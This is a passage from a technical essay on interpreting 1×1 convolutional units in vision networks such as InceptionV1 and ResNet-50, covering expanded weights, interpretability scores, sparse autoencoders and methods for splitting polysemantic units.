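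Until someone runs such a test, the claim rests on the experience of people who have spent a lot of time reading these weights. Their experience is some evidence, but it doesn't establish how many reducing units are polysemantic or whether the problem is as bad in the 3×3 branches as in the 5×5 ones.

### Expanded weights, step by step

Skipping over reducing layers can be good advice even if their units are no more polysemantic than others. The catalogue of early InceptionV1 units has labels for the channels before and after a reducing layer but none for the reducing units, so a direct connection between two labelled units is easier to interpret than a path through sixteen unlabelled ones.

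To calculate expanded weights across a reducing layer, choose a spatial unit *i*, an input channel *c* and an offset *d*. For each reducing unit *m*, multiply its weight on the input channel by the spatial unit's weight on *m* at that offset, then add up the products:

$$E(i,c,d)=\sum_m K(i,m,d)\,R(m,c)$$

Repeating this for every offset gives a small grid that shows where the input channel excites or inhibits the spatial unit. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3a, each unit has 192 such grids.

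A small example has three input channels, two reducing units, A and B, and one spatial unit whose kernel has only left, centre and right positions. The spatial unit's weights at these positions are 1, 0 and −1 on A, and −1, 0 and 1 on B. Neither reducing unit has a bias.

| Input channel | Weight into A | Weight into B | Expanded weights (left, centre, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine texture | 2 | 1 | 1, 0, −1 |
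| Smooth surface | 1 | 2 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Red | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

For fine texture on the left, the calculation is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1.

Each reducing unit responds to fine texture, smooth surfaces and red, so neither is easy to interpret on its own. The expanded weights show clearly that the spatial unit responds to fine texture on the left and a smooth surface on the right, which makes it a simple high-low frequency detector. The two reducing units' responses to red cancel, so red does not affect the spatial unit.

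Suppose the fine-texture channel is 3 on the left, the smooth-surface channel is 3 on the right, and everything else is zero. Then A is 6 on the left and 3 on the right, and B is 3 on the left and 6 on the right. The spatial unit gives (6 − 3) + (6 − 3) = 6, and the expanded weights also give 3 + 3 = 6. The results agree because neither reducing unit falls below zero, so the ReLUs change nothing. With a bias of −4 on A, its values would be 2 and −1, and the ReLU would turn the −1 into 0. The spatial unit would then give 5, while the expanded weights would still give 6.

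*Visualizing Weights* calculates expanded weights as gradients through the network, after ignoring each nonlinear step or replacing it with the closest linear one. This avoids finding and multiplying the weight matrices by hand. It also works across several layers, where the grids grow with each spatial convolution. The patterns are often strikingly smooth, and the article gives no definite explanation for this.

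Expanding weights across more layers can reveal a simpler structure. Unit 208 of mixed3b detects black and white at the centre of its window. Its strongest inputs are several units in mixed3a that distinguish black and white from colour. The expanded weights between unit 208 and conv2d2, one layer further back, show that these inputs together detect an absence of colour in the centre.

Many published weight diagrams skip over a layer in this way. For bottleneck branches, the diagrams in the catalogue of early units show the product of both layers' weights, despite the ReLU between them. A diagram of how curves in one layer excite a unit in the next may therefore include the effect of a reducing layer that it doesn't show.

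### When opposite cases cancel

*Visualizing Weights* warns that expanded weights can also hide a strong influence, as with boundary detectors. Unit 345 of mixed3b responds to the border of an object whichever side the fine texture is on. It does this by combining high-low frequency detectors that face in opposite directions. Unit 89 of conv2d2 strongly affects those detectors, but its expanded weights to unit 345 are close to zero.

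We can show how this happens by adding a unit to the small example. The original spatial unit is P, and the new unit, Q, has the opposite weights. Each has a ReLU, and a boundary detector adds their outputs.

| Picture | P after ReLU | Q after ReLU | Boundary detector | Prediction from expanded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine on the left, smooth on the right | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Smooth on the left, fine on the right | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
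| Fine everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unit detects only changes in texture, but its expanded weights are zero for every channel at every position, which would mean that texture has no effect on it. The weights are zero because those through P and Q are exact opposites and cancel when the ReLUs are ignored. With the ReLUs, only one of P and Q is active at a time, so their effects don't cancel.

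The jump that fails here skips the high-low frequency detectors, which are outputs of the previous module, rather than just a reducing layer. But skipping only a reducing layer can fail in the same way. If one reducing unit computes fine texture minus smoothness and another computes the reverse, a spatial unit that adds their rectified outputs measures the difference in either direction, but its expanded weights are again zero. The weights of complex Gabor units would cancel in a similar way if someone traced them back to the pixels, because these units' inputs include filters with opposite weights.

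The solution is to treat the cases separately. *Visualizing Weights* suggests using the gradient for a particular image, finding the largest gradient that one unit can have with respect to another, or factoring the gradients from many images into a few typical cases. In the first picture in the table, only P is active, so the gradient gives weights of 1, 0 and −1 for fine texture, which is correct for that picture. A simple check is to predict a unit's output on ordinary photographs from its expanded weights and compare it with the real output. If the two differ a lot, the ReLUs can't be ignored.

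### Skip connections in CLIP

Reading through a ResNet bottleneck means jumping over two narrow layers and accounting for the skip connection. For example, one version of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, uses a modified ResNet-50 for images. Each of the 2,048 output channels of its last block adds the output of an expanding unit to the same channel from the previous block, then applies a ReLU.

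Sometimes the skip connection and the expanding unit contribute responses to quite different things, and the final unit responds to both. This combination is called an enrichment circuit. For example, unit 34 of the final layer responds to the written word "you" and to bloody wounds. Its response to the word comes through the skip connection, while the expanding unit responds mainly to wounds.

Unit 2 responds to hats and to words such as "cap". The skip connection carries a hat detector, while the expanding unit responds to trucks, swear words and, more weakly, hats. Expanded weights let us trace connections further back without interpreting the narrow layers in between. A unit that contributes to the hat detector through the skip connection has its strongest positive connections to units for domes and clothes racks, and its strongest negative connections to units for sombreros and boots.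 This makes some sense, since a cap is round like a dome and differs from a sombrero. The expanding unit's connections are harder to explain. Its most positive connections are to units for skateboarders and cruise ships, and one of its most negative is to a unit with no clear meaning.

These labels come from optimised images and photographs, and once the units are labelled, it is easy to find a plausible story about domes. The relative size of the two contributions is more informative. To estimate it, one can feed the network the final unit's optimised image and divide the skip connection's contribution by the sum of both contributions.

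| Final unit | Skip connection | Expanding unit | Share from the skip connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | The word "you" | Bloody wounds | 99.66% |
| 295 | Daisies | Monarch butterflies | 98% |
| 11 | American football | Babies | 15% |

On about 86% of the channels, more than 90% of the input came through the skip connection. The last block changes these channels little, and its expanding unit often responds to something unrelated to what activates the final unit. For example, the expanding unit for unit 295 looks like a butterfly detector, but the photographs that most activate the final unit contain no butterflies.

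The method probably exaggerates the role of the skip connection. An optimised image tends to show whatever activates the final unit most. If that is the word "you", the image contains little that would activate the wound detector. It would be better to use many photographs that strongly activate the final unit. Photographs of the weaker feature would also show whether the expanding unit matters when its own pattern is present. The estimate covers only the end of the network, where representations may no longer change much.

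Still, these examples show a source of polysemanticity unrelated to compression. One of 2,048 channels responds to both babies and American football because a skip connection adds two signals there. Jumping over the narrow layers doesn't solve this problem. More recent work on CLIP's ResNets leaves the inside of earlier blocks unexplored. The method in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) applies only to the last layer, and even there some of the pairs of neurons and attention heads it isolates remain polysemantic.

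## Measurements of how interpretable different layers are

Testing whether reducing units are especially polysemantic requires a score for how well people understand a single unit. Researchers have used such scores to compare layers in many networks, but most of these comparisons don't group the layers by kernel size.

### The task behind the scores

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) introduced the task behind most of these scores. A participant typically sees nine example images that strongly activate a unit and nine from the opposite end of its range. The participant then picks which of two new photographs, one from each end, activates the unit more. The score is the share of correct choices, and guessing gives 50%. It measures how well people can predict a unit's activation from examples,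 without requiring them to name what the unit responds to.

For units in InceptionV1, participants were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were optimised images. Experts did no better than lay people. Optimised images are therefore useful but weaker evidence than photographs. This matters for the catalogue of early InceptionV1 units, whose labels rely partly on optimised images.

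### Human scores for 767 units

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the task to compare nine networks, including GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a wide ResNet-50. They tested 767 units, with about 30 answers per unit. With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. No newer or larger network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

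They chose each unit by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it. In ResNet-50, they picked from convolutions, normalization layers and the outputs of whole blocks, so both reducing and expanding units were eligible. In GoogLeNet, they used only the last layer of each branch, which excluded the reducing layers.

This sampling gives a rough lower limit for the average score of the 1×1 units in ResNet-50. In the standard layout, 72 of the network's 121 eligible layers are 1×1 convolutions or normalization layers directly after them. If the sample followed these proportions and averaged 80%, the 1×1 units would average about 66% even if all the other units had perfect scores. Since the other units surely weren't perfect, the real figure is probably well above that. People can clearly make sense of 1×1 units as a group, although this estimate doesn't measure reducing units in particular.

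### Replacing people with a similarity model

Human answers are expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the preprint of their 2024 paper, automated the task. Their method uses DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating examples, *q*⁺ and *q*⁻ the two new images, and *s(q,E)* the average similarity of an image to a set of examples. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

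$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big([s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)]-[s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-)]\big)\Big)$$

Each square bracket measures how much closer one new image is to the strong examples than to the weak ones. The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and the constant α adjusts the result to the range of human scores. A unit's automated score is the average of *p* over 20 such tasks.

Across the units with human scores, the correlation between the two was 0.80. Noise in the human answers would limit even a perfect method to about 0.82. Two older similarity models did much worse on individual units, with correlations of about 0.5 and 0.7, but ranked whole networks just as well. Agreement on network averages is therefore a weak test of how well a method scores individual units.

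The automated score also predicted human scores for new units. Zimmermann and colleagues used it to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in GoogLeNet and in ResNet-50, then tested them with 236 people. In both networks, the easy units had clearly higher human scores than randomly chosen units, and the hard ones had clearly lower scores.

They then scored the interpretability of more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet had the highest average score, so the clear detectors that researchers found in its 1×1 layers may make other networks seem more interpretable than they are.

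### Width and depth

Wider layers and deeper layers tended to get higher automated scores. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means that the score always rises from one group of layers to the next.

| Property of the layer | Convolution | Linear | Batch normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width relative to the network's other layers of the same type | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Depth relative to the whole network | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

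These correlations look stronger than they are because they compare group averages rather than individual layers. Width has only five groups, so a rank correlation of 0.80 could easily be chance, and the averages differ by only a few hundredths. The correlation with depth also obscures two drops. Scores start high, drop over the first fifth of the network, climb for most of the rest and drop again in the last tenth.

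The human scores showed no substantial relation with depth except in the two CLIP models, where later layers scored clearly higher. That study had far fewer units per layer, so it could have missed a weak trend.

Narrow reducing layers may force features to share units, in which case reducing units should score lower than expanding units. But the 3×3 layer in a ResNet bottleneck is as narrow as the reducing layer before it, so even a strong effect of width would not be evidence that 1×1 units are harder to interpret than spatial ones.

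Width also increases with depth. ResNet-50's reducing layers grow from 64 units in the first stage to 512 in the last, and its expanding layers from 256 to 2,048. Comparing wide layers with narrow ones therefore partly means comparing late layers with early ones, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge.

An experiment that changes the width of a layer at a fixed depth avoids this problem. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units and retrained the network to recognise scenes. The wider layer had units matching many more distinct concepts, while the network's accuracy stayed about the same. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of concepts.

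This supports an effect of width, but Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers at the same time. They also counted concepts for the whole layer, and a layer with three times as many units can match more concepts even if the average unit is no easier to understand.

### Linear layers and 1×1 convolutions

Linear layers scored slightly higher than convolutional layers in the automated study, and normalization layers mostly scored lower than both. The result for linear layers may not apply to 1×1 convolutions, even though a linear layer applied separately at every position is a 1×1 convolution.

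The scores of linear layers are probably a poor guide to how interpretable 1×1 convolutions are. "Linear" is only the layer's type in the software, and some linear layers mix positions instead of channels. ResMLP, for instance, alternates between layers that mix positions and layers that mix channels. Zimmermann and colleagues show four units that are very hard to interpret, from networks with unusually variable scores, and three of the four come from layers that mix positions. Four hand-picked units are weak evidence about the average, but they show that the label covers operations quite unlike a 1×1 convolution. Linear layers also occur in different networks from most convolutions, so the small difference in scores may be due to the networks.

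### Comparing kernel sizes

The preprint treats all convolutions as one type, so its average for a bottleneck network mostly reflects 1×1 units. With the standard layer sizes, 22,720 of the 26,496 convolutional units (86%) after ResNet-50's first layer are 1×1, so a low score for the 3×3 units would barely change the average.

Borowski and colleagues compared kernel sizes on a small scale by separating their results for GoogLeNet's four branches. Their ten participants did well on all four, including the plain 1×1 branch. This is the most direct evidence here that people can predict 1×1 units about as readily as spatial ones, but the test covered only units whose outputs leave the module, not the reducing layers. The branches differ in width as well as kernel size.

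The released human scores would allow a similar but weak comparison in ResNet-50. If the 84 units were drawn as described, about 22 should come from reducing layers and another 22 from 3×3 layers, with both groups including the normalization layers that follow. Scores in a pilot study had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which would give the difference between two groups of 22 a standard error of about 4.5 points. A real difference of less than about nine points could therefore easily go unnoticed.

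The automated score could settle the question, because it covers every unit and ResNet-50 already contains well-matched layers to compare. Each of its 16 bottleneck blocks has a 1×1 reducing layer and then a 3×3 layer with the same number of units, each followed by batch normalization and a ReLU. Comparing the two layers within each block would keep width the same and depth nearly the same. Repeating this across many bottleneck networks would show whether any difference holds generally.

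Comparing the wide ResNet-50 with the ordinary one would test how width affects reducing layers. The wide version has twice as many reducing units in each block, but the same number of blocks and expanding units. If compression makes reducing units hard to interpret, its reducing units should score higher than the ordinary version's at the same depth. Comparing the three groups of 1×1 units in mixed3b would test the same idea within one network.

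The choice task isn't quite the right measure for the claim about polysemantic units. A unit that responds to both cats and cars can still score highly, because a participant who sees both among the examples can match a new photograph to either. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) has separate measures for how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and whether they contain several distinct meanings. Applying both to the matched layers would show whether reducing units are vague, polysemantic or neither.

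### The normalization layer that improves most

Zimmermann and colleagues also scored a ResNet-50 after each of 100 training epochs. The average interpretability score jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch, then slowly fell as the network became more accurate. The last batch normalization layer of each block improved most in that first epoch. This layer directly follows the expanding 1×1 convolution, which might suggest that expanding units quickly become good detectors.

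But this batch normalization layer should score nearly the same as the convolution before it at every epoch, apart from random differences in how the tasks are put together. Outside training, batch normalization only multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. If the multiplier is positive, the same photographs activate the unit most and least in both layers. If it is negative, the photographs at the two extremes swap places, but so do the strong and weak examples, so the formula gives the same *p*.

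The exception is a multiplier of zero, which makes the unit give the same output for every photograph. Its "most activating" examples are then arbitrary, so its score should be close to 0.5. Once training moves the multiplier away from zero, the score jumps to the expanding layer's score, even if the expanding layer hasn't improved.

Some training recipes start this multiplier at zero, so that every block initially passes its input on unchanged. The preprint names its recipe, A3 from a 2021 paper by Wightman and colleagues, but doesn't give the starting value, so this explanation needs checking against the training code. It also seems inconsistent with the analysis by Zimmermann and colleagues, which excluded units with constant output and so would have removed the whole layer at the start of training. They may not have applied that rule to the untrained network, or the multiplier may have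 been tiny rather than zero.

Still, a zero or near-zero start is the best explanation I can see for a large gain in the normalization layer without a similar gain in the convolution. The scores of the expanding convolutions themselves would be better evidence of whether expanding units improve early.

The same arithmetic means that batch normalization directly after a convolution can't make the units less interpretable by this measure. The lower average for normalization layers must therefore come mainly from something else, such as which networks and layer positions are included in each average.

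### Whether individual units are special

All these scores measure how interpretable single units are. Focusing on single units makes sense only if a unit is more meaningful than an arbitrary combination of units in the same layer.

Network Dissection, the method that Zhou and colleagues used for their wider AlexNet, can test this. It uses images in which people have marked 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit, the method keeps only the places where the activation is in its top 0.5%, then measures how well those places overlap with each concept. Overlap is the area shared by the unit's places and the concept, divided by the total area they cover together. A unit counts as a detector if its best overlap exceeds 0.04, and a layer's score is the number of different concepts that its units detect.

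Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing each channel with a weighted sum of all 256. The rotation loses no information, since later layers can undo it. After they retrained the later layers, the network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotated channels and 51.9% with the original ones, but the rotated layer detected 80% fewer concepts. Smaller rotations reduced the number of concepts by less.

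So in this layer, individual units are much more meaningful than random directions. The result is also directly relevant to 1×1 convolutions, because the rotation is itself a 1×1 convolution with 256 inputs, 256 outputs, fixed random weights and no ReLU. Meaningful input channels are evidently not enough to make a 1×1 unit interpretable. When a trained 1×1 unit is a clear detector, training must have found weights that are very different from typical random weights.

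However, Zhou and colleagues tested a spatial layer, so the result may not fully apply to the 1×1 layers of a ResNet. Adding batch normalization to AlexNet significantly reduced the number of concepts its units detected. Zhou and colleagues suspect normalization makes it easier for training to rotate the channels. If they are right, single units may stand out less from combinations of units in ResNets, which normalize after every convolution.

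Random directions are also a weak baseline to compare single units against. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for better directions in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The layer's 256 channels are the output of a bottleneck stage, including the skip connection. The researchers clustered images by the layer's activations and used each cluster's centre as a direction. The images that most activated these directions looked more alike, on average, than those that most activated single units.

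This is consistent with the rotation test, because units can be more interpretable than random directions and still less interpretable than carefully chosen ones. The comparison somewhat favours clustering, because clusters group images that the network treats as similar, and similar images raise the score. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude from a 1×1 unit's low score that its layer contains no interpretable features.

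### Averages and extremes

The human and automated scores both use only the average of a unit's map over all positions. In a 14 × 14 map, a response of 10 at a single position gives an average of about 0.05, while a response of 0.1 everywhere gives 0.1. The image with the faint, widespread response therefore ranks above the one with the strong, local response. Averaging could hide what a unit does if its pattern is small, and it makes the scores a poor test of where in an image a unit responds.

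The scores also depend on using the photographs that activate a unit most strongly. In the human study, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with less extreme new images. Accuracy dropped drastically even with images at the 99th percentile of activation, which are still far above average. When the examples were optimised images, accuracy was close to chance. Units that were easy in the original task were not reliably easy in the new one. A high score therefore means that people recognise the images that activate a unit most, but they may still misjudge most of its behaviour.

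The untrained ResNet-50 already scored well above 50%, presumably because even random filters sort photographs by simple properties such as brightness and texture. The network also scored higher after one epoch of training than after 100, even though it was far more accurate after 100. Units may be easy to predict just because they are simple.

A 1×1 unit that responds only to red could get a perfect interpretability score, so a high score doesn't show that a unit detects spatial patterns. Klindt and colleagues simulated participants who compared images only by their average colour, and others who compared them by visual structure. If the structural comparison predicts a 1×1 unit well and the colour comparison doesn't, that unit would be a much better candidate for a spatial detector than one with a high score alone.

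## Choosing which units to study in depth

Cammarata and colleagues spent months studying the curve detectors in InceptionV1, whose modules output 5,488 units. Nobody can study every unit that closely, so researchers need a policy for 1×1 units. The simplest is to skip them all because they add no spatial structure. A milder policy skips only the narrow reducing layers because they compress their input. Researchers could also treat every unit alike, or study learned directions in channel space instead of units.

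### Skipping every 1×1 unit

The shuffling argument supports this policy best. Whatever its weights, a 1×1 unit never compares neighbouring values in its input, so someone who wants to know how a network detects curves should look at the kernels that do. In mixed3b, the policy would not miss any of the 30 known curve units, since they are all in the 5×5 branch.

But it would also discard the complex Gabor units, nearly half of the units that InceptionV1's modules output, and most of the layers in ResNet-50. And it conflicts with what researchers do in another kind of network.

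Transformers, the networks behind current language models, represent a text as a row of positions, one for each word or piece of a word. Every position holds a list of numbers, which correspond to channels. Attention layers carry information between positions. Feed-forward layers then process each position separately, and *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper by Vaswani and colleagues that introduced the transformer, describes such a layer as "two convolutions with kernel size 1". Its formula is

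$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\;xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

Here *x* has 512 entries and the inner layer has 2,048 values, which researchers call neurons. Each neuron has one weight per input, a bias and a ReLU, so it has the same formula as a 1×1 unit. *SqueezeBERT* (2020) shows the same equivalence for the position-wise layers of BERT, a family of language models, including the layers that prepare the inputs to attention.

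Researchers have studied feed-forward neurons in language models a great deal. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) shows one in GPT-2 Medium that responds strongly to commas in lists. Whether a comma is part of a list depends on the words around it, but the neuron takes input from only one position. Attention must already have brought information about the neighbouring words to that position, much as a 3×3 layer does with neighbouring pixels for a 1×1 unit that detects edges. Skipping 1×1 units because they lack spatial structure would therefore also mean skipping every feed-forward neuron in a language model.

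These neurons can be hard to interpret, even though researchers study them. The comma neuron, for example, also responds to diminutive adjectives and some prepositions. The comparison is also weak evidence about reducing layers, because this transformer's inner layer is four times as wide as its input, while the reducing layer in an early ResNet-50 block is a quarter as wide as its input.

### Sparse autoencoders as 1×1 layers

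The other difficulty for this policy comes from sparse autoencoders, the main tool for finding learned directions. Gorton writes the channel values *x* at one position as

$$x\simeq b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where each *d(i)* is a direction in channel space and *f(i)* is the strength of that feature. Training favours accurate reconstructions in which few features are active. In the standard design, the encoder computes each *f(i)* as a weighted sum of the channels plus a bias, followed by a ReLU.

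Gorton trained the autoencoders on channel values from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, choosing positions with large activations more often. The encoder therefore applies the same weights to each position separately, which makes it a 1×1 convolution. The table lists the layers in the main experiments and the number of features for each, calculated from the layer widths.

| Layer | Part covered | Units | Features per unit | Features |
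|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | All | 64 | 2 | 128 |
| conv2d1 | All | 64 | 4 | 256 |
| conv2d2 | All | 192 | 4 | 768 |
| mixed3a | 3×3 branch | 128 | 8 | 1,024 |
| mixed3b | 5×5 branch | 96 | 8 | 768 |

In conv2d1, the encoder is a 1×1 layer on top of another 1×1 layer, yet one of its features is a fairly clean detector of brightness gradients, which are spatial patterns. Unit 44, which is polysemantic, contributes most to that feature.

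Gorton found missing curve detectors in mixed3b, where the known curve units leave gaps because no single unit responds to certain orientations. Some of the features Gorton found closely match the known units, and others fill several of the gaps. To check them, Gorton used artificial curves, as Cammarata and colleagues had done, and plotted the responses around a circle by orientation.

Gorton also examined unit 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with stronger pressure to keep few features active. The double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features strengthened, as expected if this suspicion was right.

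Each new curve feature is a set of weights on 96 channels, with no spatial kernel of its own. The encoder can combine existing curve units into a detector for a new angle, roughly as a 1×1 unit steers a pair of Sobel filters. If these features count as curve detectors, then a 1×1 layer can output curve detectors.

The autoencoder isn't part of InceptionV1, so the result shows that a 1×1 layer can extract these curves from the channels, but not that the network's later layers do. It's also unclear whether the new detectors are separate features. If the branch represents orientation as a continuum, an autoencoder with 768 features may mark more points along it than the branch's curve units do. Removing one of the new directions and measuring the effect on later units would help to decide this.

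Similar features exist in transformers that process images. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve-detector features in the second layer of such a network. Each responds consistently to one angle, and together they cover the full range of angles. However, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) note in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that most autoencoders for images use one list of numbers for the whole image, rather than one for each position. Such an autoencoder can detect what an image contains, but it doesn't provide a map of where.

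### Skipping only the reducing layers

Skipping only the reducing layers keeps conv2d1, the expanding layers and the separate 1×1 branches. The best argument for this policy is practical, because expanded weights connect labelled units directly, without the unlabelled reducing units between them.

Expanded weights can hide influences that cancel each other out, and a reader who always skips these layers will miss any reducing unit that combines earlier detectors into a new one. Skipping them is still a sensible default if the reader checks the expanded weights against real activations and sometimes examines the skipped layers.

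### Treating every unit alike

People tend to study the units they already find striking, which gives a biased picture of a network. Drawing units at random avoids this bias. *PURE*, which looks for several meanings within a unit, includes a random sample of five units from the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50. Two appeared to have a single meaning and three to have several. Five units are too few to estimate how common multiple meanings are, but they help counter the bias of hand-picked examples.

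For language models, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) recommends that researchers "exhaust the neuron basis first", because nobody knows how much sparse autoencoders add in circuit studies. Working with neurons also avoids loading an autoencoder for every layer. But a reasonably complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Treating all units equally works well for a first pass, particularly now that automated interpretability scores make it easy to cover every unit, but we can't use it to decide which units to study for months. A unit that copies an edge channel and a unit that merges four edge channels may get equally good scores, but only the second needs its own explanation.

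### Replacing units with learned directions

*ESSI* (2026), a paper on searching for autoencoder features, describes the readable Gabor filters in the early layers of Inception as "the exception, not the norm". On this view, most units are polysemantic and the network's real features are directions that involve many units. Black and colleagues give the example of unit 233 in mixed5a, a late module of InceptionV1, which seems to respond to dog noses, metal poles and perhaps boats. If the channels are in the usual branch order, this unit belongs to the module's 1×1 branch, which holds the first 256 units. They used a version of the network with batch normalization, so the unit doesn't correspond to unit 233 of the original.

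Polysemantic units are weaker evidence for this position than they seem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that they don't by themselves show that a layer holds more features than dimensions, and that methods like sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even in a layer that doesn't. Sparse autoencoders also depend on the assumption, stated in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), that good reconstruction with few active features should yield directions that match the features the model uses. Training enforces good reconstruction and few active features, but it doesn't enforce that match.

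It is hard to check whether the resulting features make sense to people. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted an automated test from language models to images. A language model reads captions of image patches, along with a feature's activations on them, and proposes an explanation of the feature. A language model then uses that explanation to predict activations on other images, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This score did not correlate with the standard measures of autoencoder quality, and those measures did not correlate with one another. The experiments used vision transformers, so convolutional networks might behave differently, but a good value on any one measure is not enough.

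Black and colleagues raise a deeper objection. In a purely linear network, doubling all the activations in a layer would leave their meaning unchanged. With ReLUs, scaling moves some later units above their thresholds and others below, so the same direction can produce different features in later layers. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah, a related animal. A direction seems to keep its meaning over some range of activations, but the theory of learned directions doesn't specify how wide that range is.

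Researchers who use learned directions also have to choose which ones to examine. Bozoukov trained autoencoders with 16 features per unit, which gives 8,448 features for the 528 units of mixed4d, although at most 32 can be active at any one position.

Bozoukov also traced features from one module to the next. The method removes the activations most related to a feature, finds the position in the next module that changes most, and looks for the feature there that best matches the change. In one chain, features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b lead to a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which leads to features for white fluffy fur and dogs' legs. About 40% of the mixed4c feature lies in that module's 5×5 branch. This is a high share for a branch with 64 of the module's 512 units, but studying only that branch would miss most of the feature.

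Other recent work on convolutional networks suggests ways to reduce the number of features to study. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) trains an encoder to use mixed3b's activations for one image to predict the activations for 32 versions of that image, including rotations and reflections. Features that are rotated copies of one another can then be treated as a family, so studying one member in detail covers much of what there is to learn about the rest. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) builds sparse features into a convolutional network before training. This avoids the errors of an autoencoder added later, but it doesn't help explain an existing network.

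### Splitting a unit by its incoming connections

A researcher can try to separate a polysemantic unit's responses in the layer below, rather than accept the unit as it is or abandon units altogether. If a unit responds to both clocks and cauliflowers, the two responses probably arrive through different channels in that layer.

*PURE* splits units in the penultimate layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 into "virtual" units. For each unit, it takes the 100 images that activate the unit most and estimates how much each unit in the layer below contributed to the response to each image, by multiplying the lower unit's activation by the gradient. It then groups images with similar contributions into clusters, and each cluster becomes a virtual unit. One ResNet-50 unit, for example, splits into a virtual unit for printed letters and one for orcas. Another splits into one for badgers and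 one for the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs.

The clusters were more visually distinct, as measured with the image model CLIP, than those from an earlier method that used the activations of the unit's own layer. This held for all three networks and for two to five clusters. The earlier method can produce misleading clusters because those activations reflect everything in the photograph, including objects irrelevant to the unit, such as an aeroplane or boat, whereas the contributions reflect only what affected the unit. Clustering brought a large improvement for a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 units, so most may not need splitting.

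For a 1×1 unit, contributions of this kind are just the terms *W(i,j)x(j,p)* of the unit's weighted sum, leaving aside batch normalization and skip connections.

Hesse and colleagues changed the network itself, working on the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, a 1×1 expanding layer. They looked for channels that mattered to at least two image classes and, for each class, averaged the contributions from the layer below. They counted a channel as polysemantic if the cosine similarity of the two averages was below 0.5. The clock and cauliflower channel was just under this threshold, at 0.47.

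To split it, they sorted its incoming connections into those relevant mainly to clocks, those relevant mainly to cauliflowers, and the rest. Call the weighted sums over these three groups *K*, *F* and *S*. One new channel computes *K + S* and another computes *F + S*. Together they count *S* twice, so a third channel computes *S* alone and the network subtracts it:

$$(K+S)+(F+S)-S=K+F+S$$

The right-hand side is the original channel, so the network's output doesn't change. The new channels are real parts of the network, and ordinary feature visualization works on them, but it is harder to apply to *PURE*'s virtual units.

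Across all the channels that qualified, the table gives the average response of the new channels as a percentage of the original channel's response.

| Images | First new channel | Second new channel | Subtracted channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First concept | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second concept | −21% | 125% | 0% |

The separation is good, although each row adds up to 105% or 104% when it should add up to 100% by the formula. Hesse and colleagues chose their thresholds by hand and handled only two concepts at a time. Their method also depends on class labels, so it may work less well in early layers, where units respond to edges and textures that occur in every class.

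A more serious problem for 1×1 units is that a method based on incoming connections would split a good edge detector in two. The simple unit that adds the rectified Gx and −Gx channels responds equally to a vertical edge and its negative. The contributions from the layer below are (4, 0) for one and (0, 4) for the other, so their cosine similarity is 0 and the method would separate them, even though all the unit adds to its inputs is that it ignores polarity. When different input channels activate a unit, it may be mixing unrelated features or it may have learned to treat two versions of one feature alike, and the weights don't show which.

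*PURE* contains a natural example of this ambiguity. Unit 271 of its ResNet-50 responds to toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts these in separate groups, but the unit seems to respond to triangular shapes in both. Before splitting a unit, it is worth checking whether its apparent meanings share a property.

### A procedure for one unit

The first step is to find where the unit is in the network, because this determines what to compare it with. A unit after a spatial convolution and a ReLU receives new comparisons between neighbouring positions and may well combine them into something new. If there is a skip connection, its contribution needs to be measured separately. A unit before a spatial convolution should be examined along with the filters that use it. A unit in a branch of its own should be compared with the outputs of the previous module, and a unit after max pooling with the pooled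 channels.

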